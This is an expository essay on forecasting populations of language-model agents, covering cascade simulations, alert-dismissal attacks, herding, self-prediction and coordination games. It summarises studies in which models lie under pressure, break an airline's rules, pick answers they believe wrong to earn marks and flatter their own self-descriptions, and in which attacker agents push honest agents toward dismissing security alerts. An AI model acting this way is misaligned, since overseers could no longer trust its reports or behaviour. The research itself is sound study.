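Baumann and Starnini simulated social networks of 1,000 agents, all running the same small model, Mistral 7B. A few agents share a post at the start. Any other agent sees the post once one of its contacts has shared it. The agent's prompt contains the post, the number of its contacts who support the post, and an instruction to act as a user who wants to maximise engagement. The agent answers yes or no to sharing the post. An agent that declines gets the question again whenever more of its contacts share, with no record of having declined.

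There were four political posts, such as "Everybody should have the right to own a gun", and three kinds of network. Two had random links, with an average of two contacts per agent in one and five in the other. In the third, most agents had three to five contacts, but a few hubs had many more, up to 155.

An agent's response function is the probability that it takes an action, given what it sees others do. Here it is *f*(*m*, *k*), the probability that an agent with *k* contacts shares the post when *m* of them have shared it. Baumann and Starnini prompted the model 200 times for each combination of *m* and *k* and counted how often it said yes. They then applied mean-field theory, which predicts a population's behavior from the average influence its members have on one another.

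Suppose, to take a simpler case than theirs, that every agent has three contacts. It shares with probability 0.2 when one contact has shared, 0.5 when two have, and 0.8 when all three have. If two of its contacts end up sharing, it has had two chances to share. It declines both with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so it shares with probability 0.6. In general, an agent with *m* sharing contacts ends up sharing with probability

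*F*(*m*, *k*) = 1 − [1 − *f*(1, *k*)] × [1 − *f*(2, *k*)] × … × [1 − *f*(*m*, *k*)].

Now suppose that 10 percent of agents share from the start, and let *q* be the probability that any given contact shares. A contact shares either because it is one of the 10 percent or because its own two other contacts influence it. Exactly one of those two shares with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*), and both share with probability *q*², so

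*q* = 0.1 + 0.9 × [0.2 × 2*q*(1 − *q*) + 0.6 × *q*²].

Starting from *q* = 0 and repeatedly putting the result back into the formula gives 0.1, 0.138, 0.153, approaching 0.164. If each of an agent's three contacts shares with this probability, about 20 percent of all agents end up sharing. The number of sharers therefore doubles from its initial value and then stops growing. The value 0.164 is a fixed point, like the self-consistent forecast for the street festival, except that nobody announces it.

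For all four posts and all three networks, forecasts of this kind came close to the average cascade size in full simulations, where the language model made every decision. They also came close to the tipping point, the share of initial sharers at which a post reaches half the population. The largest discrepancy was for a post about defunding the police, which spread slightly earlier than predicted.

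Baumann and Starnini expected this agreement. Their agents remember nothing and see only the post and two numbers, so the response function describes them completely. The experiment is more informative about what happens when a forecaster omits one of the numbers.

### Why the fraction is not enough

An agent's probability of sharing a post depends on more than the fraction of its contacts who have shared it. When two of an agent's 10 contacts had shared, the agent shared at most 1 percent of the time. When 20 of an agent's 100 contacts had shared, the agent shared between 20 and 94 percent of the time, depending on the post. Measuring only how agents respond to the fraction would take much less work, but it would give both agents the same probability of sharing.

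To see how much this matters, Baumann and Starnini averaged the measured responses at each fraction over every number of contacts found in a network, and used the average for every agent. In the network with hubs, only 11 percent of agents have ten or more contacts, but they account for 94 percent of the weight in the average. The forecaster therefore treats everyone like a hub, and hubs respond to a smaller fraction. She predicts that a post will sweep the network if 1 percent of agents share it at the start, but the full simulations required about 6 to 15 percent. Giving more weight to the agents that a cascade is likely to reach reduced the average error in a cascade's final size from 14 to about 8 percent of the population.

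The error can also go the other way. When one of an agent's three contacts had shared the gun post, the agent shared it 82 percent of the time, while the average response gives 45 percent. In the network where agents had two contacts on average, the forecaster would miss a cascade that grew from about 1.6 percent of agents to 73 percent. The direction of the error depends on the post, so she can't fix it with a standard correction for the shape of the network.

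### Agents with a memory

Deployed agents often remember some of their past. *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (Magistrali and Shani, 2026) studies a simple case. Twelve copies of Llama 3.1 8B repeatedly decide whether to escalate or dismiss a security alert. They meet in random pairs, their instructions reward them for matching their partner's choice, and each remembers its last five meetings. After 15 rounds, attackers that always dismiss the alert replace some of the agents.

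Magistrali and Shani forecast the effect of an attack using only logs from the rounds before it. From these they calculated *g*(*d*), the average probability that an agent dismisses the alert when *d* of its last five partners did. If honest agents dismiss with probability *p* and *k* of the 12 agents are attackers, a partner dismisses with probability of about

[(12 − *k*)*p* + *k*]/12.

This determines how likely an agent is to remember zero, one, two or more dismissals. Averaging *g*(*d*) over these possibilities gives the rate at which honest agents dismiss the alert. The forecast is the value of *p* that, when used as the input to this calculation, is also the result.

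| Attackers among 12 agents | Forecast rate of dismissal by honest agents | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59.9% | 60.6% |
| 4 | 65.4% | 65.8% |
| 5 | 68.0% | 68.5% |

Without attackers the rate was about 54 percent. Magistrali and Shani recorded the forecasts before running these attacks, but they had chosen the type of model after seeing the results of attacks with one, three and six attackers. The range of outcomes was also narrow. Always forecasting 65 percent would have given an average error of 2.9 percentage points, compared with 0.6 for their method.

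Forecasts from the same logs came within five points of the average rate in populations of 24 and 48 agents, but they ran slightly high. With 24 attackers among 48 agents, for example, the forecast was 71 percent and the outcome 67 percent. The rate also fluctuated more from round to round than the model predicted. These fluctuations matter to someone who wants to know when at least three quarters of the honest agents will dismiss the alert for three rounds in a row, which the theory does not predict.

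Questioning a single agent worked less well here than for the agents without memory. When Magistrali and Shani gave one agent invented histories and predicted the population from its answers, they overestimated the rate without attackers by 18 points. The invented histories probably differed from those agents accumulate by meeting one another. In another scenario, where an explicit rule forbade dismissing the alert and the attackers gave no reasons, the single agent's answers predicted the population closely.

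Counting dismissals also stopped working when honest agents could read one another's reasons. The forecasts were too high, and the observed rate hardly rose with the number of attackers. Forecasting agents that talk to one another may require measuring how they respond to arguments, which are much harder to list than the numbers from zero to five.

### Better predictions of individuals can give worse totals

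One possible way to avoid such problems is to record agents in a real population and fit a statistical model that predicts each agent's next decision as accurately as possible. Itkin (2026) tested this approach in *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies*, using 9,455 recorded runs in which 32 agents on a network repeatedly said whether they agreed with a statement. He fitted models that used different information and compared how well they predicted the next opinion. He then had each model generate a whole run from the agents' initial opinions, using its own earlier predictions as input.

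Knowing the neighbours' opinions improved predictions of individual agents in all 16 combinations of language model, question type and test. On new questions, it also made forecasts of the group's average opinion (the share of agents who agreed) more accurate by about 1.6 percentage points. Adding past opinions improved individual predictions in 15 of the 16 combinations but did not clearly improve the group forecasts.

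A population can be forecast when its members cannot if the errors about individuals cancel, but those errors can also add up. Suppose each of 100 agents will agree with probability 0.5. One model assigns a probability of 0.6 to half of them and 0.4 to the rest, while a second assigns 0.55 to all of them. The second model is closer to the truth about every agent, but it predicts that 55 will agree, while the first correctly predicts 50. If agents tend to follow the majority, the second model's error also affects its predictions for the next round, and may grow.

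In one of Itkin's cases, for agents running a Llama model on unfamiliar networks, adding information about neighbours improved predictions of individual agents but raised the error in the predicted share who agreed from 21 to 27 points. A predictive model that ignored the other agents was worse at predicting individuals, but its error for the share was 9 points. Itkin chose this case after seeing the results, so it shows that such reversals happen but not how common they are.

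Itkin then ran a new test with 24 statements, fixing the models and comparisons in advance. Earlier, past opinions had helped forecasts for one language model and harmed them for another, but this did not clearly reappear when the forecasts started from the initial opinions. Past opinions did help forecasts for agents running Qwen once three rounds of data were available. But a network model that Itkin had fitted to the same three rounds did worse than a much simpler method, which used only the probability that an agent who agrees now will agree next time and the probability that one who disagrees now will switch. The simpler method's typical error for rounds four to six was about 6 points, compared with 19 for the network model. For agents running Gemma, neither method had a reliable advantage on both measures.

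### Eight worlds with the same songs

The forecasts so far concern averages over many simulated runs, but a real population has only one history. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) measures how much one history can differ from another. It adapts Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people could download songs by unknown bands.

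In Hashemi and colleagues' version, 720 agents take turns. All run the same model, but each is told to act as a person with a particular age, gender, country and taste in music. Each agent sees the titles of 48 new songs, picks four, reads the lyrics and decides which to recommend. Under social influence, it also sees how many recommendations each song has received so far. In the strong form, the most recommended songs come first in the list. The researchers ran eight separate worlds of this kind for each of 13 language models. Every world used the same songs and started from zero recommendations.

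For comparison, 1,440 agents running each model chose without seeing any recommendations. Hashemi and colleagues randomly split each group into halves of 720 and compared them, repeating this 1,000 times. Because these agents had no information about one another's choices, comparing two halves should give about the same result as comparing two separate worlds.

When agents chose independently, a song's share of all recommendations differed between the halves by 0.28 percentage points on average. Under strong influence, it differed between two worlds by 2.39 points, more than eight times as much. With 48 songs, the average share was about 2.1 percent, which is less than that difference. A single forecast for both worlds must miss by an average of at least half the difference between them, so even the best forecast of the songs' shares would have been off by at least 1.2 points on average.

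More agents would not necessarily have helped. Suppose there are only two songs, each starting with one recommendation, and every new agent recommends one of them with a probability equal to its current share. The first song's share eventually settles down, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100 percent. Even in an infinite population, a forecaster who knows this rule perfectly can't say beforehand where the share will settle. She can say it has a 50 percent chance of settling between 25 and 75 percent. After seeing the first 30 choices, she can also forecast the final share with a typical error of 9 points or less, compared with 29 at the start.

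Early choices were similarly informative in the experiment. For Gemma 3 4B, the least capable of the 13 models, a song's popularity among independent agents accounted for only about 1 percent of the variation in shares under strong influence, while its popularity among the first 30 agents accounted for more than 99 percent of the variation among later ones. For GPT-5, the figures were 66 and 79 percent. Questioning agents separately beforehand would therefore have predicted the recommendations of a GPT-5 population fairly well, but would have been almost useless for Gemma. More capable models generally diverged less from one world to another, relative to their independent choices.

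Some features of the outcome were much more regular than the ranking of the songs, so one could predict that there would be hits without predicting which songs they would be. Strong influence made success more unequal for all 13 models. Average inequality rose from 0.45 to 0.79, on a scale where 0 means that all songs are equally popular and values near 1 mean that one song gets almost everything.

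Hashemi and colleagues did not measure response functions or try to forecast their worlds, so their results do not refute the mean-field approach. A forecaster who simulated many worlds from measured responses might well get the probabilities right. But the results do show that a large population need not have a predictable total, even if all its members run the same model. A forecaster also cannot count on the effects of early accidents fading. In the original experiment, people's later choices moved closer to the independent ranking in 15 of 16 worlds, whereas under strong influence the agents' choices barely moved closer on average. This comparison is rough, because the people listened to music and the agents read lyrics.

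### Forecasting from inside the population

All the successful forecasts came from researchers outside the systems they were forecasting. A member of Baumann and Starnini's network would have to include itself in its forecast, but in a population of 1,000 its own choice directly changes the total by only 0.1% of the population. Away from a tipping point, it could ignore its own effect and still predict the average size of a cascade. Near a tipping point, some cascades reach most of the network while others with the same number of initial sharers stop early. Few cascades are then close to the average size, and one agent's choice may determine which outcome occurs.

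The member would also need the measurements, which took about two million queries per post. Simulating one cascade in the network with hubs takes at most about 6,000 queries, because agents there have about six contacts on average and answer at most one question per contact. Measuring the response function is therefore worthwhile for someone who forecasts many cascades, such as the platform's owner. An agent with only enough computing power for its own decisions could neither measure the function nor simulate a cascade. It might measure a few combinations and estimate the rest, but Baumann and Starnini leave open whether agents' responses are regular enough for that.

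The agents in these experiments also kept the same model and instructions throughout a run. If a developer replaced the model, a forecaster who knew how many agents had changed could measure the new responses and repeat the calculation. Agents that learn new ways of responding during the measurement would be harder to forecast, and none of the four studies includes any. Even Magistrali and Shani's attackers followed a fixed rule. No agent in the four studies had anything to gain by being unpredictable, but an attacker who worked out the forecast could change tactics to make it wrong, as the fraudster would against the bank.

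The agents also never saw a forecast. If the platform announced that a post was about to spread widely, agents might respond to the announcement as well as to their contacts, and *f*(*m*, *k*) would no longer describe them. The forecaster could add the announcement to the prompt, measure the responses again, and look for a self-consistent forecast. None of the four studies tests whether this works.

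## Does similarity help AI models predict one another?

Some of the impossibility results concern predictors that have little in common. Foster and Young's players have tastes drawn independently at random, and Nachbar's players start with beliefs that exclude each other's plans. AI agents may be much more alike. If the bank and the fraudster build their agents on the same language model, the two agents are nearly copies of each other.

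An agent facing a copy of itself might not need to run the copy's program, because it could predict the copy's action by working out what it would do in the same position. Meulemans and colleagues develop this idea and note that agents can be similar because they share a base model or because they separately found the same solution to a problem. They also prove that an agent that favours simple hypotheses will expect some similarity from the start. Two unrelated programs of a million bits each take about two million bits to describe, while two copies take little more than one million, so a world with copies is much simpler.

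A sceptic can reply that an agent can use itself as a model of others only if it knows how it would behave, and that copies with opposed goals are still opponents. Experiments have mostly tested the first point.

### Can a language model predict itself?

A language model normally starts each conversation afresh, so a model that predicts what it would do in another conversation is predicting a copy of itself.

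In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models questions such as whether they would continue a given number sequence with an even or an odd number. The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning. The researchers then gave it the sequence in a separate conversation and checked whether its answer had been right. At first, GPT-4o was right 32.6 percent of the time, about as often as if it always guessed the most common answer. After training on examples of its own behaviour, it was right 49.4 percent of the time on new sets of questions.

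They also trained models on one another's behaviour. The table shows how often each was right.

| Predictor | Predicting Llama 70B | Predicting GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

Each model predicted its own behaviour better than other models did. GPT-4o still predicted Llama less accurately than Llama predicted itself, even when given more examples of Llama's behaviour. Binder and colleagues concluded that models have privileged access to facts about themselves, meaning access that an outsider who sees only their behaviour lacks. They suggested that a model might internally work out its answer and then use it to predict the property asked about. This would be a very quick simulation, but it could only cover short answers. The trained models could not predict the name of the main character in a story they would write. Llama had no advantage in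 predicting whether it would change its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" It was right 74.5 percent of the time, while GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5 percent of the time. The training also did not clearly improve the models' ability to coordinate with copies of themselves.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, pointed to a simpler explanation, which is that every model resembles itself more than it resembles any other. If a model's answers reflect general habits it shares with similar models, they will fit its own behaviour best even if it has no special access to itself.

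To separate privileged access from similarity, researchers tested 21 open models, including some that differed only in the random numbers used to start training. They measured which of two sentences each model assigned a higher probability, then asked the model which sentence was better. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a nearly identical model. This shows that comparing very different models can't establish privileged access. It doesn't refute Binder and colleagues, who had trained their models to predict themselves.

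The result is less discouraging for an agent trying to predict its equals than for someone who wants a model to explain itself. The agent doesn't need privileged access as long as its answers fit the other agent, and each near-twin's answers fitted the other model as well as they fitted the model that gave them. A bigger problem is that the fit was poor in every case, with a correlation that never exceeded 0.25 in the test of grammar.

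Later results are mixed. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, asked models to guess their temperature, a setting that controls how randomly they choose words. The models guessed other models' temperatures as well as their own. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) explains that the clues are in the text, so any reader can use them.

By contrast, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, found that models without special training predicted their own behavior better than other models could. The tasks included predicting one of the first ten words of an answer and predicting a choice in an ethical dilemma. GPT-5.2 could also partly predict how reasoning would change its choices. When it guessed, without reasoning first, what it would choose after reasoning, the guess was closer to its eventual choices than the choice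 it made without reasoning. But the study did not compare nearly identical models, so the objection about similarity still applies. Models that did well on one task also did not reliably do well on the others.

Some of the evidence concerns internal states rather than future behaviour. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) inserted the activity pattern for a concept, such as text in capital letters, into a model. Under the best conditions, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20 percent of the time. A model with this ability could still be unable to predict its future behaviour. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which reviews several of these experiments, describes the results on privileged access as mixed.

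### Strangers to themselves

In *Strangers to Themselves* (September 2026), Blandfort and Pawar tested predictions of behaviour that matters more than the second letter of an answer. Their nine evaluations covered behaviour such as lying under pressure, demographic bias and breaking an airline's rules. The 12 entries were six smaller models and two versions each of Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, one with a reasoning mode and one without.

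Blandfort and Pawar measured how often a model gave up a correct answer when the user insisted on another. They measured this rate separately for each academic subject, asked the model to predict the rates, and calculated the correlation between the predicted and measured rates. Suppose a model gives up 10 percent of its correct answers in history, 20 percent in law and 30 percent in physics. If it predicts 40, 50 and 60 percent, the correlation is 1, although every prediction is 30 points too high. If it predicts 20, 10 and 30 percent, the correlation is 0.5. A model that predicts the same rate for every subject scores zero. The score therefore measures how well a model predicts which subjects have higher rates, but not whether its predictions are too high or too low overall.

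The table gives the average correlation over models and evaluations.

| What Blandfort and Pawar used to predict a model's behaviour | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Its own answers, given only a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Its own answers, given its measured behaviour in other situations | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4's answers, given the same record | 0.28 |
| Its own answers, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
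| Its answers about "capable AI agents in general", given the same questions | 0.28 |
| The average of other models' answers about themselves, given the same questions | 0.35 |
| The average of other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

A correlation of 0.24 accounts for about 6 percent of the variation in a model's behaviour, and one of 0.35 for about 12 percent. Averaging several models' answers cancels out errors specific to one model, so poor self-knowledge does not explain all of the difference.

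A fairer comparison is to take one model's answers at a time and measure how well they fit each model's behaviour. The answers correlated at 0.27 with the behaviour of the model that gave them and at 0.25 with that of other models. A model therefore predicted a copy of itself hardly better than it predicted a model from another company.

In some evaluations, models may have had little to learn about themselves. On a test of factual knowledge, only about 4 percent of the reliable variation between subjects was specific to one model, because the same subjects were hard for all the models. In some evaluations where agents used tools, the figure reached about 97 percent, but the models' own answers were still poor guides.

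The models also described themselves too favourably. When Blandfort and Pawar asked them to predict harmful behaviour from a description, their predictions were 15 percentage points lower for "you" than for AI agents in general. To predict whether a copy would cheat it, an agent might do better to ask what capable AI agents usually do. The models' answers to that question were less flattering and predicted behaviour at least as well.

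Training a model on records of its own behaviour improved the kind of prediction it was trained to make. But the training also changed the model's behaviour, so its predictions partly described how it had behaved before. Blandfort and Pawar call this a fixed-point problem. A similar problem arises when a traffic forecast is retrained on data that the last forecast changed.

Stronger models were not clearly better at reporting on themselves, though the data are consistent with a modest improvement. The experiment also tested predictions of rates across many situations, which are harder to predict than the next word, so its results don't contradict the findings about short answers. But such rates are probably more useful to an agent that has to deal with others over weeks.

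### Predicting an agent in a new situation

In these experiments, a record of past behaviour was more useful than being the same model. But an agent may have to predict another in a situation that neither has met before. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, study what an observer can conclude about how an agent will behave in such a situation. They assume that the agent chooses whatever it expects to work best, and that both it and the observer know the effects of its decisions in the familiar setting.

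In one example, a medical AI chooses between treatments A and B. Two in five patients have normal blood pressure. A helps half of these patients, and B helps all of them. Each treatment helps one in three of the other patients. Overall, A helps 40 percent of patients and B helps 60 percent, so the AI prefers B.

Now all the patients start taking a second drug that makes their blood pressure normal. B helped everyone who had normal blood pressure before, but patients whose blood pressure is normal only because of the second drug may respond differently, and nobody has seen how. Two AIs could agree about everything observed so far and hold opposite beliefs about these patients.

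| | Helped by A | Helped by B | Preferred treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed before the new drug | 40% | 60% | B |
| What the first AI expects with the drug | 20% | 80% | B |
| What the second AI expects with the drug | 80% | 40% | A |

More generally, let *P* be the share of patients who already had normal blood pressure, and let *a* and *b* be the shares of them whom A and B help. In the worst case for B, it helps none of the remaining patients and A helps all of them. The observer can be certain that the AI won't choose A only if B still comes out ahead, which requires

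*Pb* > *Pa* + (1 − *P*).

Here the left side is 0.4 and the right side is 0.8. With the same success rates, *P* would have to be above two thirds. The smaller the difference between the treatments, the larger *P* has to be. Even if B helped everyone and A helped nobody, *P* would have to be above one half. So the observer can be certain only if the new situation was already common in the old setting.

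Watching the agent in more settings narrows the possibilities. But if the agent learns that something has changed, and the observer knows nothing about how it interprets the change, the observer can't rule out any decision. An agent is also harder to predict when the goal it pursues only correlates with the measured one.

These limits rule out certainty, but most people would sensibly bet that the AI will choose B. The limits also apply to an observer whose only evidence is behaviour. An exact copy of the first AI has the same beliefs about the patients, so it will choose B as well if someone describes the new case to it in full. This is the best argument for similarity, because the copy can provide information that no record of past behaviour contains.

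But the two AIs in the table have identical records, so an identical record doesn't show that two agents are copies. Models trained separately by different companies may pass all the same tests and then disagree in the first unfamiliar case.

### Games between copies

If a copy faces exactly the same choice, an agent can choose and assume that the copy will do the same, without knowing its own choice in advance. Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, tested 13 models in games where this might help. They told each player that the other was running the same model, and the players moved once, without communicating. Scores ran from −1 for the worst possible joint result to 1 for the best, with 0 meaning that the players did as well together as in a Nash equilibrium.

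Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1 in five of seven types of two-player game. Many smaller models also scored well when the players had to make the same choice. When the players had to make different choices, several of the smaller models scored below −0.5, because both copies kept choosing the same thing.

Suppose two drivers who want to avoid each other must each choose one of two roads. If each independently chooses the north road with probability *p*, they take different roads with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is never more than one half. Copies of a model in identical positions cannot do better without some way to tell themselves apart. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in these games, so its copies probably used some difference between their positions, such as which of them was the first player.

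The models did much worse in larger groups. With two teams of two or three agents and three actions to choose from, nearly all the models scored below the equilibrium in most games. Sinishaw and colleagues suggest that it is harder to guess how several teammates will divide themselves among the actions than to match one partner. They left the two strongest models out of these tests because of the cost.

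These results do not show that the models made use of being told they were paired with copies of themselves. Every player was told this, so the experiment has no comparison with players who were told their partner was a different model. A model that always picks the most obvious option will match its copy without using this information.

An AI model may be able to match the choices of other models. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) describes tasks in which different models had to choose the same option, such as a number from 1 to 100, without communicating. They often did as well as people or better, but failed on questions that depended on subtle cultural context.

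*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) describes another convention, in a game where two players want to attend the same event but the first prefers opera and the second football. In one version of the experiment, the players mostly or always met at the opera in eleven of twelve pairings, regardless of which model had which role.

Cooperation was more fragile. In the prisoner's dilemma, the larger models always cooperated with copies of themselves and with one another, but when one of them met a small model that defected, both ended up defecting. An agent that had only played against copies of itself would have badly mispredicted such a meeting.

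### What copies do not share

Agents built on the same model share the tendencies its training produced. Agents from different companies share some of these too, because developers train them on similar text for similar purposes. In one of Blandfort and Pawar's evaluations, a model could earn marks by choosing an answer it believed was wrong. The average behaviour of other models predicted where it would do this, with a correlation of 0.89. For breaking an airline's rules, the correlation was −0.09, but this figure is uncertain because it is based on at most seven tasks per model.

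Similarity helps much less in predicting behaviour that depends on what an agent has acquired since its training. A change of setting can also affect behaviour. For example, Claude Sonnet 5 refused to answer one group of questions about its behaviour with reasoning turned off, but answered them with reasoning turned on. An agent that knows which model it is facing may not know whether that model has reasoning turned on.

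Different memories can make two copies behave even more differently. This is probably why Magistrali and Shani's single agent with invented histories was a poor guide to a population of its copies, which had been through different meetings. Tools have a similar effect. If only one copy can search the news, the other can perhaps predict that it will search, but not what it will find or do as a result.

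Different goals cause a more serious difficulty. Two copies playing matching pennies know how their opponent reasons, but each can foresee any step the other can, so they are no better off than Holmes and Moriarty. If both stop reasoning about each other and toss a fair coin, each can correctly forecast a 50 percent chance of heads, as two strangers could.

*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) provides some evidence about how well models forecast one another in a conflict, though the models were different. Claude, GPT-5.2 and Gemini simulated nuclear crises and predicted each opponent's next action on an escalation ladder where 1,000 meant strategic nuclear war. Their average errors were 85, 97 and 149 points. The forecasts were often accurate but could be "catastrophically wrong when it mattered most". It is hard to know whether 85 points is a good result. If opponents usually repeated their last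 action, always predicting a repeat might have done as well.

### A test of forecasting between equals

None of these experiments has equally capable agents forecast each other's choices in both cooperative and competitive tasks. An experiment that did could settle how much similarity helps. Researchers would choose two models, X and Y, with about the same general ability, and pair X with X, Y with Y, and X with Y. Before each choice, each agent would privately write down the probability of each action its partner might take.

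One task could be the problem of the two friends trying to meet at the same café. The other could be matching pennies with private payoffs, as in the ice-cream game. The researchers would tell some agents truthfully whether they were facing a copy and tell others nothing. This would separate the effect of being similar from the effect of knowing it.

They would then compare the forecasts with simple alternatives, such as always saying 50 percent, predicting that the partner will repeat its last action, or using how often it took each action in past rounds. An outside model should also make forecasts from the same record, as in Blandfort and Pawar's study. If the outside model does as well as the copy, the record explains the copy's accuracy, rather than its similarity to the partner.

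The score could be the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, as with the rain forecasts. Against a player who shows heads 70 percent of the time, always forecasting 50 percent gives an average of 0.25, while the correct forecast gives 0.21. The difference is small, so the researchers would need a couple of hundred independent rounds to detect it reliably. Against a player who tosses a fair coin, no forecaster can expect to do better than 0.25, so failing to beat that figure would not mean incompetence.

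The main test would compare model X's forecasts of another copy of X with model Y's forecasts of X, giving both forecasters the same information. If X is better, the researchers could change one copy's memory, tools or instructions, one at a time, to see which change removes the advantage. If X had an advantage in the café scenario but not in matching pennies, that would mean similarity helps agents who want to be predictable and does little for opponents.

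## What happens when many agents act on the same forecast?

If a thousand drivers use copies of the same model, and it predicts that the north road will be clear, they will all take that road and jam it. On one view, agents who act on forecasts destroy the regularities that made forecasting possible, much as traders in Grossman and Stiglitz's model compete away the value of their information. On another view, such mistakes correct themselves. Drivers who sat in today's jam will avoid the road tomorrow, so traffic keeps returning to a level that anyone can forecast. The outcome depends largely on how many agents act on the same forecast and how different their methods are.

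### The El Farol problem

In *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (1994), the economist Brian Arthur studied this question with a puzzle about El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. Each week 100 people decide independently whether to go. The evening is pleasant if fewer than 60 come, so each person goes if she expects fewer than 60 and stays home if she expects more. She cannot consult the others and knows only how many people came in past weeks.

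If a newspaper forecasts an attendance of 55 and everybody believes it, all 100 people go. If they believe a forecast of 70, nobody goes. A forecast of exactly 60 gives readers no reason to prefer either choice, so it comes true only if they happen to split 60 to 40. No other forecast can come true if everybody believes it.

The forecast can still be useful if few people see it. Suppose each of 100 people would otherwise go with probability 0.55, so expected attendance is 55. Each person who reads the forecast goes for certain, which adds 0.45 to expected attendance. Ten readers raise it to 59.5, and the bar is still just pleasant on average. Twenty readers raise it to 64, and the readers would have done better to stay at home.

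Arthur then simulated 100 people who did not share a forecast. He gave each a random handful of simple forecasting rules, and each week each person acted on whichever of their rules had been most accurate. If the last five attendances were 76, 40, 56, 22 and 35, the rule "same as last week" forecasts 35 and "same as five weeks ago" forecasts 76, so people using the first rule go and people using the second stay home.

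Attendance varied irregularly from week to week, but its average always converged to 60. Regular cycles soon disappeared, because people whose rules detected a cycle stayed away on nights when those rules forecast a crowd. On average, 40 percent of the rules in use forecast more than 60 people and 60 percent forecast fewer, although people kept changing which rules they used. Arthur explains that if 70 percent of the rules in use forecast a crowd for a long time, only about 30 people would come, so rules that forecast about 30 would become the most accurate and more people would go. This works only if the rules' forecasts differ enough, because if every rule forecast fewer than 60, all 100 people would go every week.

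Nothing in the simulation was random after the first week, so an outside observer who knew everyone's rules could have calculated each week's attendance in advance. The irregular attendance was a problem for the people inside the simulation, who did not know one another's rules.

Arthur wrote that he would be surprised if more intelligent rules changed these results in any important way. In *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality Reconsidered*, Fogel, Chellapilla and Angeline (1999) let each person improve ten formulas every week by making random changes and keeping the formulas that best fitted the last 12 weeks. After the first 100 weeks, attendance averaged about 56, and none of their 300 runs settled near 60. In a typical run, attendance had a standard deviation of 17.6, much higher than the 4.9 it would have had if each person had ignored the past and gone with probability 0.6.

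Fogel and colleagues concluded that one can learn little about such a system from its average attendance, which seems right for someone deciding whether to go this Thursday. But they also calculated how often each level of attendance should occur in the long run, and 300 new runs matched the calculation. An observer who had watched many similar populations could therefore give well-calibrated probabilities for attendance on a distant Thursday, though the likely range would be wide.

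### Why the variety of strategies matters

Moro's *The Minority Game* explains how Challet and Zhang simplified Arthur's puzzle into a game that physicists could analyse. An odd number of players repeatedly choose one of two sides, and those on the less crowded side win. A strategy is a table that gives a choice for every possible record of recent winning sides. If players remember three rounds, the table has eight rows, so there are 2<sup>8</sup>, or 256, possible strategies. If they remember six, the table has 64 rows and there are about 18 billion billion. Each player receives two strategies at random and uses whichever would have done better so far.

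Savit, Manuca and Riolo, in *Adaptive Competition, Market Efficiency, Phase Transitions and Spin-Glasses*, simulated 101 players. If the players had chosen sides by tossing fair coins, the number on each side would have had a standard deviation of about 5. Players with short memories produced much larger swings. The swings were smallest, and smaller than with coin tosses, when players remembered six rounds. With longer memories, the swings slowly grew back to the coin-tossing level. For *N* players who remember *m* rounds, the size of the swings relative to chance depends only on 2<sup>*m*</sup>/*N*, and is lowest when this ratio is about one half.

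Short memories cause large swings because they allow few distinct strategies, so many players hold similar ones. Suppose the left side won the last time a certain sequence occurred. When the sequence occurs again, strategies that recommend left have just gained a point, and most players who hold one will use it. Only the players whose two strategies both recommend right will go right. They make up about a quarter of all players, and the rest go left and lose.

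A large population can be forecast even when its members are unpredictable if their choices are independent, because those choices average out. But if three quarters of the players move together, they remain three quarters of the population however large it is. In Savit and colleagues' simulations, quadrupling the number of players roughly quadrupled the swings when memories were short, but only doubled them when memories were long.

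The same simulations support part of the claim that acting on forecasts destroys predictability. When players remembered four rounds, no player won more than half the time in the long run, and the last four winning sides gave no information about the next one, but the last five did. By competing, the players had removed every pattern short enough for them to see and created a longer one. Someone with a slightly longer memory could have predicted them, though presumably not for long if everyone else's memory improved too.

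### AI agents competing for limited places

Johnson (2026) studied a similar problem with language models in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*. Seven agents repeatedly decided whether to try to use a resource with room for one to six of them, such as a row of car chargers. The models had only 124 to 410 million parameters and included GPT-2, released in 2019.

Each model read a list of recent demand, such as 3, 1, 2, 4, and gave probabilities for the next number. Separate software, which was given the capacity, added up the probabilities of all the numbers within it. If the total was 0.7, an agent that followed its forecast tried to use the resource with probability 0.7, and an agent that opposed its forecast did so with probability 0.3. Most agents began between these extremes, and those that could learn changed how far they followed their forecasts.

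Johnson compared five levels of sophistication.

| Level | Language models | Agents learn | Agents sense others and form groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identical (in effect, a weighted coin) | No | No |
| 2 | Identical | Yes | No |
| 3 | Different | No | No |
| 4 | Different | Yes | No |
| 5 | Different | Yes | Yes |

With room for three agents or fewer, level 1 caused the fewest overloads and level 2 the most, because identical agents that learn can all end up moving together. With room for four or more, levels 4 and 5 did best. The results changed when the capacity was about half the number of agents. Johnson found the same with 11 and 15 agents.

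At level 5, the agents usually split into two opposing groups of three, with one agent in neither. Three agents that act together will overload two chargers but not four. Grouping still helped when places were scarce, because it kept even more agents from moving together. With 15 agents, it reduced overloads by 11.9 percentage points when there were six places but raised them by 8.9 points when there were ten.

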